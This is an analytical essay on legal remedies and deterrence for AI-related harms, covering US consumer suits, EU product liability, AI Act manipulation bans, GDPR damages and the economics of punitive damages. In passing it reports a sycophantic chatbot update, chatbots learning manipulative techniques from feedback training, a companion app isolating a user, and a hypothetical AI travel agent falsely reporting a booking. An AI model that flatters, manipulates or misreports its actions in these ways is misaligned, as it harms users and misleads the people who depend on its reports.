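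*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models. It would be remarkable for one state's court to order that pause under a consumer statute, and the pause has little to do with sycophancy. A court that agreed with the states about dependency could more naturally require OpenAI to test for it before releasing a model, or to report the results accurately.

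### The subpoenas

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and how it deals with sycophancy, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

The FTC has its own investigation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC may close the investigation without bringing a case.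 As described, the states' request deals more directly with what OpenAI optimises than the FTC's does.

### Subscriptions and rents

Consumer protection law is strongest when people lose money. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it signed people up to Prime, its paid membership, without their informed consent and made it hard to leave. The cancellation process, which Amazon called "Iliad", had four pages and fifteen options. The number of subscribers is a proxy goal, because someone who cannot find the cancel button counts the same as someone happy to pay. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected clearer designs because those designs reduced revenue.

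Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people, give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling as easy as joining.

The FTC relied partly on a 2010 statute on online subscriptions, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken it by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. The statute also allows penalties for a first offence. Under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its quickest way of getting refunds. No comparable federal statute covers engagement optimisation.

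In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, under antitrust law, which protects competition and so covers harm to tenants who were never deceived. They alleged that RealPage used competing landlords' private data in its recommendations and so helped the landlords keep rents up together. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to train its models on private data less than a year old and to stop using rivals' private data to set current recommendations. It paid no penalty to the federal government. In a separate class action, landlords including Greystar, the largest in the country, agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million.

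The settlement restricts the data the software can use but not the goal it optimizes for. A landlord may still use an algorithm that raises rents as high as tenants will bear, as long as it uses only the landlord's own records and public information. A tenant who pays too much because of such a program has no antitrust claim and probably no deception claim.

### Promising less

A company can avoid much of deception law by saying less about its product. If OpenAI stopped telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, a future deception suit would lose its best evidence, even if the model flattered teenagers as much as before. Biedscheid's order in New Mexico has a similar weakness. He described accurate disclosure as a centrepiece of the remedy, and the order requires Meta to show teenagers a banner linking to safety information at least once a week. Some parents may act on that information,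 but a link is unlikely to do much for a teenager who already finds Instagram hard to put down.

Unfairness law is harder to escape this way, because a company can treat people unfairly without promising them anything. But warnings also help companies here, because a company that has plainly told users a feature can become compulsive can argue that they could reasonably have avoided the injury, though that argument is weaker when the user is a child.

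### Private claims and arbitration

Many state statutes require a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. California's unfair competition law, which the ChatGPT plaintiffs in San Francisco are using, is one of them. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." could meet this requirement by showing that they would not have bought them without that label. Allan Brooks, who blames ChatGPT for a delusional disorder, could make the same argument about any subscription fees he paid. If he won, he could recover the fees but no damages for the disorder, because a private plaintiff under this statute can generally obtain only restitution and an injunction. Someone who developed the same disorder on a free account might have no claim under the statute.

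For small financial losses, the practical way to sue is a class action, which combines many people's claims. Companies can often prevent this with an arbitration clause, which requires customers to bring disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator. Few people will do that over $30 or one month of a chatbot subscription. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained of being charged about $30 in tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against contracts that barred such customers from suing as a class.

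Arbitration clauses do not bind the FTC or a state attorney general, who never agreed to them, and minors can often void contracts they have accepted. Lawyers also now file thousands of arbitration claims at once, so the company must pay a fee on each. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed more than 75,000 claims, mostly over recordings made by its Echo speakers.

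## How does European law divide the same harms?

From 9 December 2026, people in much of the European Union who become clinically depressed because of a defective chatbot will be able to sue its developer without proving that anyone was careless. Someone who loses only money, privacy or a fair chance at a job will have to rely on other laws, some of which provide no compensation.

EU laws take two main forms. A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, while a directive requires each state to pass its own law that meets common requirements. The lonely man whose companion chatbot learned to keep him at home had very little recourse in the United States, but if he lived in Berlin, he could try to seek a remedy under several of these laws.

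### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It makes software a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. It also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. American judges still disagree about whether apps and chatbots are products.

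The directive does not treat information as a product, however, and it excludes the content of e-books and media files. *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old law, concerned an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

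A chatbot company could argue that its product's answers are information too. This argument seems weaker for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because the software's function is to produce answers, and the directive is meant to cover damage that software causes when it runs. But the Court of Justice would have to settle the point.

Claimants can recover under the directive only for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, such damage means a medically certified condition that affects someone's general state of health and could require treatment. Allan Brooks, who blames ChatGPT for a delusional disorder, would not have to argue in Europe that his illness was physical.

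The lonely man has no diagnosable illness, so he would recover nothing. If he developed clinical depression, he could claim for treatment, lost wages and, as far as German law allows, his suffering.

Under the directive, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A customer who buys a more expensive ticket because an AI travel agent falsely reported a booking therefore has no claim under it, and neither does an applicant whom biased software rejects. If the rejection made the applicant clinically depressed, the depression would count as damage, but the software might still not be defective. The legal scholar Shu Li argues in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* that discriminatory data alone would not make a recruitment system defective, because the test for defectiveness concerns safety.

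Under that test, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and its fitness for use is explicitly irrelevant. This helps people harmed by engagement optimisation, because a feed that holds attention as its owner intended could still be unsafe. Courts must consider how users, including children, will foreseeably behave. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer like the one that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit would help a company less here. The lonely man would still have to persuade a judge that people are entitled to expect a companion app not to discourage them from seeing their friends.

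### Proving the defect

Claimants in many European countries have had much less access to a company's internal documents than claimants in the United States. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

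The court must presume that the product is defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to provide.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

If the claimant establishes a defect that typically causes the kind of damage suffered, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical or scientific complexity still makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

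The rule on complexity seems well suited to AI, and the preamble mentions machine learning. But the hardest question in the lonely man's case would be why he became depressed, which is only partly about software. A court could still apply the rule, because the preamble also mentions the link between a drug and the onset of an illness. He would then have to show that the chatbot was a likely cause of his depression, and the company would reply that he was lonely before he downloaded it.

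### Which products and which countries

The directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. (The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date of 9 December.) Older national laws still govern a chatbot launched in November 2026, unless the company later modifies it substantially. An update can count as a substantial modification if it makes the product more dangerous and changes its performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might qualify.

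Many member states will miss the 9 December deadline for passing their own laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as Nicolas reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

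Delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it. If Spain is late, its courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. An injured person might also be able to sue the Spanish state for failing to act.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to make it easier to claim for some of the excluded harms. Its AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims for any damage that national law already recognised. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output.

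The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage, which is the lonely man's main problem. His companion app would probably not have counted as high-risk, so he could not have used the disclosure rule. Job applicants would have gained more, because the EU classes recruitment software as high-risk. But Li doubts that people who suspect hidden discrimination could have found enough evidence to obtain disclosure.

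Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) argued in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* that the proposal was too weak, because easing the burden of proof was not enough when language models behave unpredictably. They favoured moving towards strict liability. However, extending strict liability to every financial loss would revive the concern about unlimited liability behind the decision in *Ultramares*.

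The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules.

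### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, bans an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

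The company might breach the ban even if it never meant its chatbot to manipulate the lonely man. The Commission recognises in its 2025 guidelines on the ban that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example when training on human feedback rewards them. This happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The Act's preamble also covers harm that accumulates over time. The man would find it harder to show that accurate reminders and sympathy impaired his ability to decide for himself.

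A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines do not count loneliness as such a situation because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it could still violate the first ban.

The Act does not give him a right to damages. He can complain to a national authority, and a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act more widely on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

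National law might fill the gap. Under Germany's civil code, anyone who culpably breaks a law meant to protect others is liable for the resulting damage. The lonely man's lawyer could argue that the ban on manipulation is such a law, but the courts have not settled this.

### Compensation under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to damages for distress. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage because a company broke the regulation can claim compensation. In European law, non-material damage means harm that is neither financial nor physical.

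The Court of Justice explained the right in *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies, and linked one man to a party he found offensive. He claimed €1,000 for the distress this caused him. The Court held that a claimant must prove a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between them, but that national courts cannot reject a claim merely because the distress was not serious enough.

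Later rulings have mostly helped claimants:

- In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which followed a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage.
- In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023), it held that a company that breaks the rules must prove it was not at fault. It also held that damages under Article 82 compensate the victim and do not punish the company.
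- In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), where a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person, it accepted that feelings such as worry or annoyance can be damage if the claimant proves them and their negative consequences.

The lonely man would first have to identify a breach. The GDPR restricts what a company may do even with information that people volunteer. Information about his mental health has extra protection, and a company usually needs his explicit consent to use it. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly for processing users' data without a valid legal basis.

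Even so, the GDPR would compensate him for unlawful use of his data rather than for manipulation as such. If he had validly agreed to the company's use of his conversations, he might have no claim. Otherwise, he would still need to show that the unlawful processing led to his isolation.

### Platforms, equality and collective actions

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a platform's breach of its duties. It mainly covers services that carry other people's content, so it is more useful against feeds than against a chatbot that writes its own answers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to users' mental well-being and offer a feed that is not based on profiling.

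Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, used the act to challenge engagement ranking. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but switched people back to the ranked one when they reopened the app. In October 2025, an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to make the apps remember each user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for every day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The order was interim, and Meta said it would appeal. The order made the algorithm easier to avoid without changing it, a remedy the New Mexico judge did not impose.

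European equality law covers some decisions that American law leaves out. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles the American doctrine of disparate impact. For race, the prohibition extends beyond jobs and housing to health care and other services. A Black patient who lost a place in a care programme because an algorithm predicted costs instead of illness could bring a claim that would probably fail in the United States. EU rules on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation are narrower and mainly cover employment.

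Compensation can be modest. Li points out that German law caps it at three months' pay, but only for rejected job applicants who would not have got the job anyway. Equality law would not help the lonely man unless the chatbot had treated him worse because of a protected trait.

His best option may be to ask a consumer organisation to sue. A 2020 directive lets approved organisations bring collective actions over breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. An organisation that asks only for an order to stop the conduct does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss, so it could seek to stop the chatbot's manipulation even if no user could win damages. To get compensation for users, it would need another law that gives them a right to it, because the directive provides only the procedure.

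### Four obstacles to compensation

Li and Heine (2026) identify four obstacles to obtaining compensation for AI-related harm through tort law. One is recognising the harm. Li notes that when a platform uses AI to manipulate its users, courts are unlikely to treat the loss of autonomy alone as damage, and the users may not notice it. The lonely man, for example, may not have noticed any loss, since he gave his app five stars.

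Pure economic loss is another obstacle, and a greater one in some countries than in others. Germany's general rule on negligence protects interests such as health, freedom and property, but not wealth as such. French law has no such list and in principle compensates any certain and direct loss that someone's fault causes. The stranger whom an AI agent defrauds in Ramakrishnan's example would therefore have a better chance of winning a claim against a careless developer in France than in Germany.

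Courts also struggle to decide how much to award for non-material damage. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which outsiders had scraped data from Facebook profiles. It held that losing control of personal data was damage even without proof of further harm, and suggested about €100 as compensation. In 2025, the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 after a Commission website had passed his internet address to Meta in the United States. These amounts are small, but if all the roughly six million German users in the Facebook leak received €100, Meta would owe about €600 million.

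The last obstacle is that national rules differ, which Li and Heine call federalism. The revised Product Liability Directive reduces these differences but does not remove them. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for presuming a defect in complex cases, and questions whether the directive allows this. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product.

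Li and Heine suggest classifying AI systems by the kind of harm they may cause and developing ways to compensate people outside tort law. A compensation fund could pay people whose losses are too small or too hard to prove in court. But the fund would give developers little reason to change what they optimise unless they paid into it according to the harm their products caused.

### The United Kingdom

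CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland also has to implement the revised directive by 9 December. The rest of the United Kingdom does not, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products there. The Act's definition of personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition, so a claim for depression is possible in principle. A claimant would first have to show that a chatbot is a product under a law written before consumer software moved online.

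British data protection law also compensates people for distress. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that claimants do not have to show that their distress was serious. But claims on behalf of large groups are difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because the law then in force required proof of damage for each person.

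### Addictive design

European regulators have challenged engagement optimisation more directly than most private claimants have. In 2024, the Commission investigated a TikTok programme that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU and promised not to bring it back.

In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's main app broke the Digital Services Act because of its addictive design. It pointed to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommendation system. It also thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children used the app at night. The Commission suggested TikTok would need to change its recommendation system as well as the features around it. TikTok rejected the findings. A final decision against a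 platform can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, and could help users prove a breach if they later claim compensation.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. A review it published in 2024 estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on engagement-based recommendation algorithms for minors.

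Users' remedies for addictive design would depend largely on where lawmakers put any new ban. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already gives consumers a right to remedies that include compensation, so users could sue over addictive design themselves if lawmakers added the ban there. If lawmakers gave enforcement only to regulators, the lonely man could complain but would still receive no compensation.

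## Can the threat of damages change what developers optimise?

A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. Economists regard this incentive as the main justification for liability. Insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply than lawsuits can, as Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, so lawsuits are worth the extra expense only if they make people more careful. When an AI system pursues a proxy goal, being more careful can mean giving up a profitable design, and a company is unlikely to do that if most of the people it harms never recover damages.

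### The theory

Suppose a company spends x on precautions. An accident that causes harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The expected cost to everyone is

x + p(x)h

The best level of precaution minimises x + p(x)h, where x is the company's spending on precaution, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. The company should keep spending until an extra dollar would no longer prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, a level economists call efficient care. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever the accident happens, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, and it minimises them by choosing that same level.

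A negligence rule can also lead a company to take the efficient level of care. A company that took the required care pays no damages, so if the court requires the efficient level, the company will meet it. But the court has to work out what that level is, which is harder for the weight a ranking formula gives to replies than for the brakes on a car.

Negligence also does little to limit how much of an activity takes place. A platform that took every precaution a court required would owe nothing for the harm that remained, so it would have no reason to reduce the hours children spend on it. Shavell says the same of any decision that courts have trouble judging, such as research and development. The choice of a training target is probably also hard for courts to judge.

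Both rules work only if the company expects to pay. If only a share q of the harm leads to payment, the company minimises x + q·p(x)h instead, and takes only as much care as a smaller harm, qh, would justify.

### An invented example

Suppose a platform retunes its feed for engagement and earns an extra $50 million. The change makes 10,000 people depressed, and a court would value each injury at $30,000, or $300 million in total. If every victim won damages, the platform would lose $250 million on the change and would abandon it. But if only 2 percent won, it would pay 200 people a total of $6 million and keep the design.

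Punitive damages raise the bill. The table shows what happens as total damages, including the compensation itself, rise to a multiple of compensation.

| Total damages as a multiple of compensation | Platform pays | Left from the $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no punitive damages) | $6 million | $44 million |
| 2 (punitive damages equal to compensation) | $12 million | $38 million |
| 8.3 | $50 million | nothing |
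| 10 | $60 million | −$10 million |
| 50 | $300 million | −$250 million |

The Los Angeles jury in Kaley's case set punitive damages equal to compensation, which in this example would leave the platform with $38 million. The design would become unprofitable if total damages exceeded about 8.3 times the harm. Making the platform pay for all the harm, which economists call full internalisation, would require damages of 50 times the harm. This follows from Shavell's general rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of liability, which here is 0.02.

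Weak liability may still affect the platform's smaller decisions. Suppose that muting notifications at night would cost it $1 million in revenue and prevent 2,000 of the 10,000 injuries. At a 2 percent recovery rate, this would save $1.2 million in damages, so the platform would do it. Replacing the ranking target would cost $50 million and save at most $6 million in damages, so the platform would keep the target.

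These figures leave out legal fees and bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that companies fear the reputational damage from a lawsuit more than the money they might have to pay. If fees and lost goodwill came to more than $44 million, the platform would drop the design even with no punitive damages. But a large company with few competitors may not lose that much goodwill, especially if its users' friends are all on the same app.

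### How large can punitive damages be?

The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it threw out a punitive award of $145 million to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation from their insurer. The Court said that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, the most a court can allow may be an equal amount.

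Punitive damages within the higher limit could just about deter the platform. The required multiple of 8.3 means punitive damages of 7.3 times compensation. If all 200 successful plaintiffs received punitive damages of nine times their compensation, the platform would pay $60 million in total. But every jury would have to find the serious misconduct that punitive damages require. If half of them did not, the platform would pay $33 million and keep the design.

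Full internalisation would require punitive damages of 49 times compensation, and the US Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to the economic argument for such awards. Utah's courts defended the award against State Farm partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases, but the Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the couple who sued. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, although the jury may consider those injuries when judging how badly the company behaved. Total damages of 50 times compensation would charge the platform for the other 98 percent of victims, which is very close to what the Court forbade.

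The Supreme Court said in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a higher ratio of punitive damages to compensation may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), the Seventh Circuit upheld punitive damages of 37 times compensation against a motel that had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs. Judge Richard Posner reasoned partly that a company that often escapes detection should pay more when it is caught. But the guests had each received only $5,000 in compensation, and a judge may be less willing to apply such a high ratio to $30,000, or to Kaley's $3 million.

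Civil penalties can avoid the problem of missing plaintiffs. New Mexico's consumer statute allows up to $5,000 a violation, so 10,000 violations could cost the platform the full $50 million it had gained. The penalties would remove the whole profit only if the state were certain to win the maximum, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

### Four reasons to prefer liability or regulation

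*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that help decide whether a society should control a risk through liability or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

The first factor partly favours liability for proxy goals. A platform knows its ranking formula, can test alternatives on millions of users and is better placed than an official to find the cheapest fix. But it can know how its system works without knowing whom the system hurts. Liability works best when victims notice the harm, because they then bring that information to court. Someone who becomes depressed will notice the depression, though perhaps not its cause. Patients whom the health-cost algorithm ranked too low had no way to notice, so a regulator who can demand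 records has a clear advantage in finding discrimination.

Ability to pay limits the threat of damages less for the largest companies. Meta or Google could pay $300 million, but a small maker of companion chatbots might have only $20 million in assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay a judgment in full. Once its expected damages exceed $20 million, further harm adds nothing to what it can be made to pay.

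The strongest reason for regulation here is that developers are likely to escape suit. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) notes that people often do not sue over harm that is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source, mainly citing health and environmental risks. Depression linked to a feed and discrimination by software are both hard to trace. A customer who overpays by $30 may know who is responsible and sensibly decide not to sue, which removes a threat that might have led the company to fix the problem cheaply.

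Running costs could favour either courts or regulators. Courts spend money only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to inspect harmless products too. But Shavell reports estimates that lawsuits incur a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. That ratio is likely to be higher for cases about depression, since each one needs its own medical evidence. Discrimination and overcharging may be cheaper to prove, because one set of records can cover thousands of people.

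Together, the factors favour regulation for most diffuse harm from proxy goals, but it is usually best to keep liability as well. In Shavell's model, a regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones. Liability gives the most dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it otherwise would.

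In the model, however, liability adds nothing if lawsuits are so rare that no company does more than the standard requires. A 2 percent recovery rate might be low enough for that, depending on how much the company would have to give up. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) considers a tax as another way to make up for missing lawsuits. A tax on engagement tuning would require the government to estimate the harm in advance, which would be difficult because researchers disagree so much about the effects of social media.

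### Weil's case for stronger liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that liability directly addresses the central problem with advanced AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Economists call this a negative externality. A rule that made developers pay would leave them free to choose the precautions.

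Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) proposes two changes to American law. The first is strict liability for some harms from AI. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil says courts do not count deciding not to build the system as one. The second change would allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness. Weil wants courts to use them to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

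Weil designed these proposals for catastrophes, and they only partly fit harms such as depression or discrimination. Weil would extend the existing doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but that doctrine concerns physical harm. A court could apply it to an AI system that might cause a deadly accident but not to a social media feed. A legislature could write a broader rule.

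The argument for larger punitive damages is, if anything, stronger for engagement tuning than for catastrophes. Weil acknowledges that no court has based punitive damages on harm that has not happened. But courts typically award them when a defendant has already hurt many people who are unlikely to sue successfully, which fits the platform in the example.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about strict liability, partly over companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion under one plan and $5 trillion under the other, more profitable plan. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to prefer the safer plan. Under negligence, choosing the safer plan might persuade a jury that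 the developer was careful and owes nothing. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company with $20 million in assets, but not to a company that can easily pay for harm caused by its feed.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. Weil argues that a negligence plaintiff will struggle to prove that a skipped test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would help someone hurt by the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released without testing for sycophancy.

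That reasoning works less well for ordinary engagement tuning, because the plaintiff cannot point to a test the company skipped. The company knew what the ranking did and intended it. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would not have to prove what a reasonable company would have optimised for, so Weil has the better argument on this point. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the ranking caused the depression, and that requirement is one of the main reasons so few victims recover damages.

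### Taking away the profit

A court could also ignore the size of the harm and take what the company earned from causing it, a remedy called disgorgement. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2024), in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, propose using the law of unjust enrichment to do this when a platform's personalisation discriminates illegally, knowingly exploits vulnerable users, or promotes extreme, divisive or false content that damages democracy.

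Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan mainly argue that gains are easier to measure than harm. Political polarisation is spread over millions of people and has no obvious price, whereas the revenue goes to one company and is recorded in its accounts. A Facebook report found that the company had sold more than $150,000 of advertisements that facilitated human trafficking. *Wired* calculated that Meta had earned at least $30.3 million over almost four years from advertisements by accounts it later removed for deceptive coordinated activity. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan add that a plaintiff would not have to identify an injured person, and that platforms would probably respond by changing what they optimise for.

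In the invented example, one successful lawsuit for disgorgement would take the platform's whole $50 million gain, while compensating 200 people would cost it $6 million. If the platform were sure to lose the disgorgement suit, it would have no reason to keep the design. But if it had an even chance of winning, it would expect to keep $25 million, so deterring it would require a penalty on top of disgorgement.

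The $50 million would also be harder to calculate than the advertising figures suggest. Nobody disputes which advertisements the traffickers bought, but to work out how much a platform gained from a ranking target, a court would have to compare the platform's revenue with what it would have earned from a different ranking. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept that this is more complex but think courts can manage it. They may be right, because companies such as Twitter have run similar comparisons.

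Disgorgement also faces a more basic difficulty, because the gain has to be unjust. American courts usually order it for conduct that is already a legal wrong, such as fraud or misuse of confidential information. Discriminatory advertising for jobs or housing qualifies, and Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan sensibly call it a good starting point. Showing adults posts that make them angry is not ordinarily unlawful, so a judge would have little law to rely on in finding the profit unjust. Section 230 and the First Amendment could also block such a claim.

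Federal courts have been more open to disgorgement for misuse of data. Gergen, in *Unjust Enrichment in the USA*, describes the Ninth Circuit's Facebook tracking decision as perhaps the year's most important in practice, because it let users seek the company's profits without proving that the tracking had harmed them. The Supreme Court tightened the rules on standing in *TransUnion* the following year, so other courts may not go as far.

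### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan's main objection to relying on liability is that it discourages companies from studying the harm they cause. A company that tests its product can cite the tests as proof of care. But the results may also help plaintiffs prove that the product caused their injuries. They may also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

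Without any research on its users' mental health, the invented platform expects to pay $6 million in compensation and keep $44 million. Suppose an internal study linked the new ranking to depression clearly enough for 10 percent of victims to recover damages. Compensation would rise to $30 million. If juries added an equal amount in punitive damages because the company had known, the total would be $60 million, and the platform would have to drop the design. The platform would therefore be better off never commissioning the study, even though society needs it.

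Companies in other industries face the same temptation, which Ramakrishnan notes is familiar from litigation over toxic chemicals. But makers of chemicals and cars also answer to regulators who can require tests and punish concealment. AI developers have faced much less such regulation, and the public depends heavily on them because they employ so many of the people who understand the technology.

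A company can be liable for a danger it should have known about, so refusing to look for one would not necessarily protect it. But it is harder to prove that the company should have known without documents, and such a finding rarely supports punitive damages.

Supporters of strict liability could reply that under their rule a company pays whether or not it knew about the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem. Evidence of knowledge would still increase punitive damages and awards for suffering. Evidence that the product causes harm would become even more dangerous to the company, because the company could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

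Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls, and the social media lawsuits have made public much of what Meta's researchers wrote. But if companies learn from these cases to write less down, later plaintiffs will find less.

Legislatures could change developers' incentives by making ignorance of harm more expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that harm someone and have failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for such failures. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough and concludes that the law has to require the investigations directly.

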